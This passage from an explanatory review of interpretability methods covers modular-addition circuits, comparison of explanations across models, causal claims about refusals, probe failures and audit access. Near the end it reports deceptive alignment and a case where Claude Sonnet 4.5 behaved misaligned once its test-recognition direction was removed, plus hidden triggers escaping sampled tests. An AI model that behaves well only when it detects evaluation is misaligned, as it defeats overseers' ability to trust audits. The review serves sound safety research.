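Some disagreements have turned out to be smaller than researchers thought. The best example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Earlier work had found two circuits for it in small transformers. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two inputs, while the "pizza" circuit averages their points on the circle. One network could contain both, which seemed to show that networks learn the same task in fundamentally different ways.

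McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits carry out the same, more general algorithm. It resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

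In the networks, a typical neuron's input rises and falls as a wave around the circle. Modulo 66, a neuron whose wave repeats 11 times responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Because 67 is prime, no such exact groups exist modulo 67, and a neuron instead responds to numbers that are close together once the circle is reordered to match its wave. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. After reordering, neurons from clock circuits, pizza circuits and simple multi-layer networks look alike.

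Combining waves of different frequencies singles out the answer. Their model of the network's score for a candidate answer *k* to *i* + *j* modulo *n* is

*h*(*k*) = the sum over frequencies *f* of cos(2π*f*(*k* − *i* − *j*)/*n*).

Every term is 1 for the right answer, while the terms for other answers partly cancel. With *n* = 7 and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours about 0.62. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer −0.5. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*. By their bound, six random frequencies for *n* = 100 have a 90% chance of separating the right answer from every other answer by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. For *n* = 10,000, nine are enough.

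The evidence covers multi-layer networks and transformers with one to four layers, many training settings, and both prime and composite values of *n*. The number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed a second type of wave.

However, McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition. They conjecture that the result holds for all groups, because other researchers had found circuits based on exact cosets in networks that learned to combine permutations. Groups are mathematical structures that generalise addition, and there are many between modular addition and permutations that they haven't tested. Extending the result to language would be even harder, since nobody has a theory of next-word prediction that they could use to work out which waves to look for.

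### Comparing explanations without naming them

Researchers can't write down the algorithm behind most of a language model's behaviours. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first finding it. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

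They start by making variants of each model, changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour, so each variant should have the same explanation as its original. Then they compare activations, counting two models as similar if a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other. If two models have different explanations, a variant should be closer to its own original than to the other model. If the models share an explanation, the variant should be closer to its original only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 for models that the test always tells apart to 1 for models that it can't tell apart.

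Sun and Toneva first used a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-built transformers for six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so it also reflected broader similarities.

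They then applied the test to the task with Mary and John, on GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Earlier studies had found one circuit across the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger model in the same family. A few pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

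The method still depends partly on choosing units. Making the variants requires knowing which parts are irrelevant to the behaviour, and for this task Sun and Toneva took that information from published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the score. The method also measures similarity with linear transformations, which brings back the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned. It has had only a preliminary test on open-ended prediction, in which GPT-2's prediction of closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation resembled identifying parts of speech more than its prediction of tokens in general did. This result is plausible but only suggestive, and it covers a small part of what the model does.

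### Disagreement at one scale and agreement at another

Clock and pizza circuits differ in how they combine the two inputs. Someone who wants to edit one of these networks needs to know which circuit it contains, but the difference doesn't matter for explaining why modular addition needs so few frequencies. The network can therefore have several good sets of units at a fine scale and one good description at a coarser scale.

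A coarse description can fit many networks just because it is vague. "The network adds numbers modulo *n*" fits every successful network, but it doesn't explain how any of them works. The account by McCracken and colleagues is more useful because it could have been wrong. For example, there would be no reason to expect a network that memorised every sum to use waves whose number grows with the logarithm of *n*.

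The evidence against uniqueness also doesn't show that every choice is equally good. In the second XOR network, 52 of the 56 algorithms failed, although all 56 give the right output for every input. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed on new names. When several explanations pass, the tests may simply have been too weak to distinguish them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests making the tests stricter by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

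Some ties between explanations may be permanent. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so they can use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network were tied in this way, researchers could choose the one that is easier to measure without losing any predictions.

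How much uniqueness researchers need also depends on their goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that to classify activations, it may be enough to know the features up to a reversible linear mixture, because a straight boundary between two classes stays straight under such a mixture. Steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, even if the axes within it are arbitrary. Editing a single piece of knowledge probably requires identifying its individual feature, so the low agreement between sparse autoencoders is a much more serious problem for editing.

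These results weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has a unique best explanation, but researchers could still search more modestly for natural units by looking for what all the surviving explanations share. In the second XOR network, for instance, all four successful algorithms distinguish whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. That is a fact about the network, whichever of the four a researcher prefers.

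## What limited access can and cannot establish

The researchers who counted explanations of the XOR networks could read and set every neuron. Most people who want to explain a commercial chatbot can do neither, so they can tell fewer explanations apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, one of them magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

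### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *R* be 1 when a chatbot refuses, and let *h* be some of its activations. An association means that *h* helps to predict refusals:

*p*(*R* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*R*).

An interventional claim is about *p*(*R* | *do*(*h* = *h′*)), the probability of a refusal when someone sets *h* to *h′*. A counterfactual claim is about a single run, such as the claim that a chatbot that complied with a harmful prompt would have refused if *h* had been *h′*. Evidence of an association doesn't establish an interventional claim, and an average effect doesn't establish what would have happened on a particular run.

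Better access doesn't always let an investigator make a new kind of claim. Someone who can only send text can still intervene on that text, as in the synonym swaps. Someone who can read every activation but set none knows much more about the network, but can find only associations between its activations and its refusals. The table extends Joshi and colleagues' analysis of refusal to several levels of access.

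| Access | Claims it can support | Claims people often make that it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replacing this word lowers refusals on prompts like these. | The model refuses because of an internal estimate of harm. The model has no hidden trigger. |
| Text and token probabilities | This rewording makes a refusal less likely, even when the reply stays the same. | The model knows that the request is harmful. |
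| Reading activations | A probe can predict refusals from this layer. | This layer decides whether to refuse. |
| Setting some activations | Changing this head changes refusals on the tested prompts. | This head is the refusal mechanism. The model can't refuse without it. |
| Reading and setting all activations | On this run, this change would have produced a refusal. This small causal model matches the network on the tested interventions. | No other explanation fits. The explanation will hold for new prompts and other models. |

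Any claim in the last column could be true, but the access in its row isn't enough to show it. For example, restoring one head's activation might be sufficient to bring back a refusal even if another route through the network could produce the same refusal without that head.

### Two neurons at four levels of access

The earlier two-neuron network shows what each step adds. In that network, *s* = *a* + *b*, *h*₁ = *s* + *z*, *h*₂ = *s* − *z* and *y* = 1.5*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ = 2*s* + *z*.

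Suppose an investigator can only submit inputs and read the output, and correctly assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Four queries are enough to find the formula. Setting all three inputs to zero gives 0, and setting *a*, *b* or *z* to 1 on its own gives 2, 2 or 1. The investigator can now predict every output, but cannot determine from any number of queries whether the network first computes *s* or the rival quantity *t* = 2*b* + *z*.

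Now suppose the investigator can also read *h*₁, but not *h*₂, on a dataset where *s* and *z* vary independently. Fitting a straight line that predicts *y* from *h*₁ gives the slope

(2 Var(*s*) + Var(*z*)) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*z*)).

If both variances are 1, the slope is 1.5. If *z* has variance 4 instead, the slope is 1.2, although the network hasn't changed. *h*₁ explains 90% of the variance of *y* in both datasets, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the difference. The slope changes because of the unread neuron, *h*₂. When the variances are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are uncorrelated. When *z* varies more, *h*₂ tends to fall as *h*₁ rises, so the slope includes part of *h*₂'s effect.

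Setting *h*₁ removes this problem. Raising it by 1 while leaving *h*₂ alone raises *y* by 1.5 on every input. This establishes the effect of intervening on the neuron, but not the effect of *s*. Because *s* is (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and *z* is (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2, the change raises both *s* and *z* by 0.5. The 1.5 is the sum of their effects, 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5, and changing *h*₁ alone can't separate them.

An investigator who can read and set both neurons can raise both by 1, which raises *s* by 1 and leaves *z* unchanged. The output then rises by 2, which is the effect of *s* alone. Reading both neurons also rules out the rival hypothesis, because it shows that the hidden layer can't carry *t*. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) produce the same hidden activations, (7, −1), although *t* is 8 for one and 6 for the other.

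Joshi and colleagues argue that most patching experiments support only interventional claims, because a counterfactual claim also requires specifying what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a question about a single neuron in a network without randomness. As Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention determine the output of such a network, so an investigator can rerun the same input with the neuron changed. But their point applies to variables like *s*. On the input (1, 2, 4), changing *s* from 3 to 6 gives an output of 16 if *z* stays at 4, but 19 if *h*₂ stays at −1, because *z* then rises to 7. Even complete access to the network doesn't determine which case someone means by "if *s* had been 6".

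People who see only a chatbot's text can't tell from one try of each prompt whether rewording it changed the response, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If a chatbot refuses a prompt and then answers a reworded version, it might have answered the original on a second try. Repeating both versions many times shows how the rewording affects the refusal rate, but not what caused a particular refusal.

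### Probes on unfamiliar data

The change in slope from 1.5 to 1.2 is a small case of distribution shift, in which a method is applied to data unlike the data it was fitted to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no properties of text, some directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then tested eight of the properties on altered text, such as translated prompts or prompts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes trained directly on activations generally performed better on the altered text.

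One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. On English prompts its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.99. On French prompts the AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Testing only in English would have given almost perfect evidence for a label that was too broad. Another feature distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, and an ordinary probe relied on the same accidental difference.

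Joshi and colleagues see the failures under distribution shift as a problem of identifiability, since the training data didn't determine which features would generalise. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trace the failures more specifically to the directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries. They built artificial activations from known concepts so that they could check the answers. They then gave an algorithm the true directions and had it work out the active concepts afresh for each input. It recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data, but still failed when given the directions that an autoencoder had learned. Better dictionaries might therefore reveal more without more access, although nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model.

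A linear probe could fail to find a concept that is present in a layer's activations, so its failure is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if a layer represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a suitable non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the non-linear method but not for the linear one.

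A probe's success in predicting a property doesn't prove that the model uses that property, either. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned to predict randomly assigned labels, and others in which a probe's accuracy on a property didn't track how much the model's task depended on that property.

Setting activations can help researchers decide which ones to read. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open-weight models whether programs were correct, and tried to predict when the models' verdicts would be right. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controlled the verdict, then trained a probe on it. When the programming language changed, this probe's AUC for Qwen3-Coder-30B was 0.09 higher than that of the model's own token probabilities and 0.04 higher than that of the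 best method that didn't use interventions. Comparisons like this measure how much deeper access helps. Here the gain was modest, and it didn't carry over consistently to gpt-oss-20b or to a different set of programming problems.

Developers with complete access have the same trouble. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

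### Interactions between components

In patching experiments, researchers choose what to copy in and how to score the result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that these choices are part of the evidence, and cite earlier work in which patching results changed with the altered prompt and the metric. Asiaee found that the metric also affected results in a small image classifier. When each variable had a 50% chance of being swapped, one explanation scored 0.67 if the score counted matching answers but 0.58 if it compared the full output probabilities, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. When the chance was 20% or less, the two metrics gave statistically indistinguishable scores.

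Researchers also choose the direction of the patch. In noising, they run the model on the original prompt and copy in a component's activation from the altered prompt. In denoising, they run it on the altered prompt and copy in the activation from the original. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two methods measure different quantities and that the difference is an interaction effect. This effect reflects how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model.

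Suppose an output depends on one component, *m*, and on everything else, *b*. Both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Writing *Y*(*m*, *b*) for the output,

noising effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)

denoising effect = *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

If the output is the larger of *m* and *b*, then *b* can stand in for *m*. The noising effect is 0, the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the output is *m* × *b*, both are necessary, so the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. A researcher using only one of the two procedures would miss the component in one of these cases. In the two-neuron network, the interaction is always zero because the output is a weighted sum. In other networks, it can be larger when the activations differ more between the two prompts and when the later layers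 are more strongly curved.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, scoring the model by how far it preferred the right name to the wrong one. One attention head, which copies the right name to the output, had a denoising effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect was only 0.29, the twelfth largest. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with denoising effects near zero, because their output matters only when other heads can use it.

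The agreement between the two procedures depended on how the prompt was altered. Their rank correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it repeated no name. Swapping the names isn't clearly the better choice, though, because it pushed all four induction heads out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including one that had ranked second with the other kind of prompt.

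Effects measured separately also can't simply be added to get their combined effect. Replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but replacing those of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit's heads had been replaced, so replacing them as well raised the score by 1.08.

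An attention head's measured effect includes the response of the rest of the network. Biologists have had similar trouble with brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song area disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the area recovered. The effect of the brief silencing included the disturbance it caused downstream.

### The cost of testing combinations

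Testing the heads of GPT-2 small one by one takes 144 interventions on each prompt. There are 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 groups of three, and 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets in total, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all, and current models are typically much larger than GPT-2 small.

Researchers can avoid most of this work if they already have a good idea of which components do similar jobs. The original study of the circuit found backup heads by disabling the main name-copying heads as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated that kind of test and found that one backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were disabled. Another changed from harming the model's performance to helping it. But three heads that earlier work had described as backups behaved about the same either way. These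 tests required setting several activations at once, so outsiders could not have found this through an interface that let them change only one component at a time.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using interactions as a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, rather than trying to remove them from the results. Checking a single head for interactions takes only the four runs in the formulas above, but it doesn't show which other heads are involved.

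### Certifying a claim from a sample

Researchers cannot run every intervention, so they have to generalise from a sample. Asiaee's certification method does this for any score between 0 and 1. The researcher declares a population of inputs, a rule for drawing interventions, and a way of scoring each result. After every test, the method gives an interval for the average score. With 95% probability, the true average lies inside all of these intervals, so the researcher can check the interval after each test and stop as soon as its lower end passes a target.

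The researcher can also look harder for failures without distorting the average. Each result receives the weight

*w* = Π(*i*) / *q*(*i*),

where Π(*i*) is the probability of intervention *i* under the declared rule and *q*(*i*) is the probability with which the researcher actually drew it. If someone draws a suspicious intervention ten times as often as the rule specifies, each result from it counts a tenth as much. Drawing some interventions by the original rule keeps the weights from becoming too large.

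For a 13-head circuit on the names task, the method needed 102 tests to certify that restoring the circuit recovered at least 90% of GPT-2 small's original behaviour on average. A simpler method that ignores how much the scores vary needed 1,875 tests. However, a circuit of only three heads passed the same threshold after 110 tests. Both certificates are valid, but neither shows which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee accepts this limit and describes the method as a way to estimate a quantity reliably rather than to show that it captures the network's causal structure.

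A certificate also holds only for the declared rule. One simplified version of the image classifier agreed with the original after 99% of interventions when each variable had a 10% chance of being swapped, but after only 69% when the chance was 50%. An average can hide rare failures. If a hidden trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a few thousand random prompts will almost certainly miss it. Choosing the best of many candidates requires a further correction. The simplest one keeps the overall chance of error at 5% across all 144 heads by limiting each interval's error rate to about 0.035%.

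Certification could help people without internal access. Outsiders could specify the inputs, interventions and score, and the developer could run the tests and publish the results. The outsiders would not need to see any activations, but they would have to trust that the developer had tested the right model and reported every run.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers can also study a model whose weights are public and argue that a closed model works the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A short lag makes it more likely that an open-weight model can do the same things as the closed model, but it is little evidence that the two do them in the same way.

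Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out. This suggests that a claim about an algorithm is more likely to transfer to another model than a claim about a particular head or neuron. But Sun and Toneva's results suggest that explanations transfer much worse between model families than within them, and a closed model usually belongs to a family that outsiders have never examined.

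A measurement method may not transfer even between models in the same family. With altered prompts that repeated no name, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.51 in GPT-2 small but 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A researcher who had concluded from GPT-2 small that either method was acceptable would have been wrong about GPT-2 medium.

Joshi and colleagues recommend a branch of causal inference called transportability, which specifies when a causal effect found in one setting will hold in another. To use it, researchers must state how the two settings differ. This is difficult for a closed model because many of the relevant differences are in the training data and the weights.

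Outsiders can still use an open-weight stand-in to predict how changing a prompt will affect the closed model's output, then test that prediction. Suppose a circuit in the stand-in implies that moving an alarming word to the end of a prompt will halve refusals. If the change has no effect on the closed model, the explanation doesn't transfer. If refusals do halve, the explanation becomes more credible, but a different circuit could produce the same result. The prediction should therefore be one that doesn't also follow from rival explanations.

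### Evaluators inside laboratories

If developers let outside evaluators work on the closed model itself, the evaluators could avoid drawing conclusions about it from a different model. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to weights, activations and gradients, and to documents about how a developer built and tested the model. They suggested that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through restricted interfaces to reduce the risk of leaking the weights.

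The access evaluators have described is narrower. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model. In the same year, Anthropic described giving British and American government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, internal documentation, and the scores its safety classifiers assigned to their attempts. This is much more than a customer gets, and it lets evaluators check whether safeguards hide a dangerous ability, or whether a model mentions that it is being tested. But reasoning text and classifier scores aren't activations, so they support claims from the upper rows of the table.

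Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour aren't reliable against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, researchers subtracted the direction for test recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared that an evaluator who could not change activations would have missed.

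Evaluators with that ability would still need enough time and computing power to test combinations of components, and the freedom to choose their own inputs. If they could read every activation but only on prompts the developer selected, they could make the same mistake as someone who tested the living-room feature only in English.
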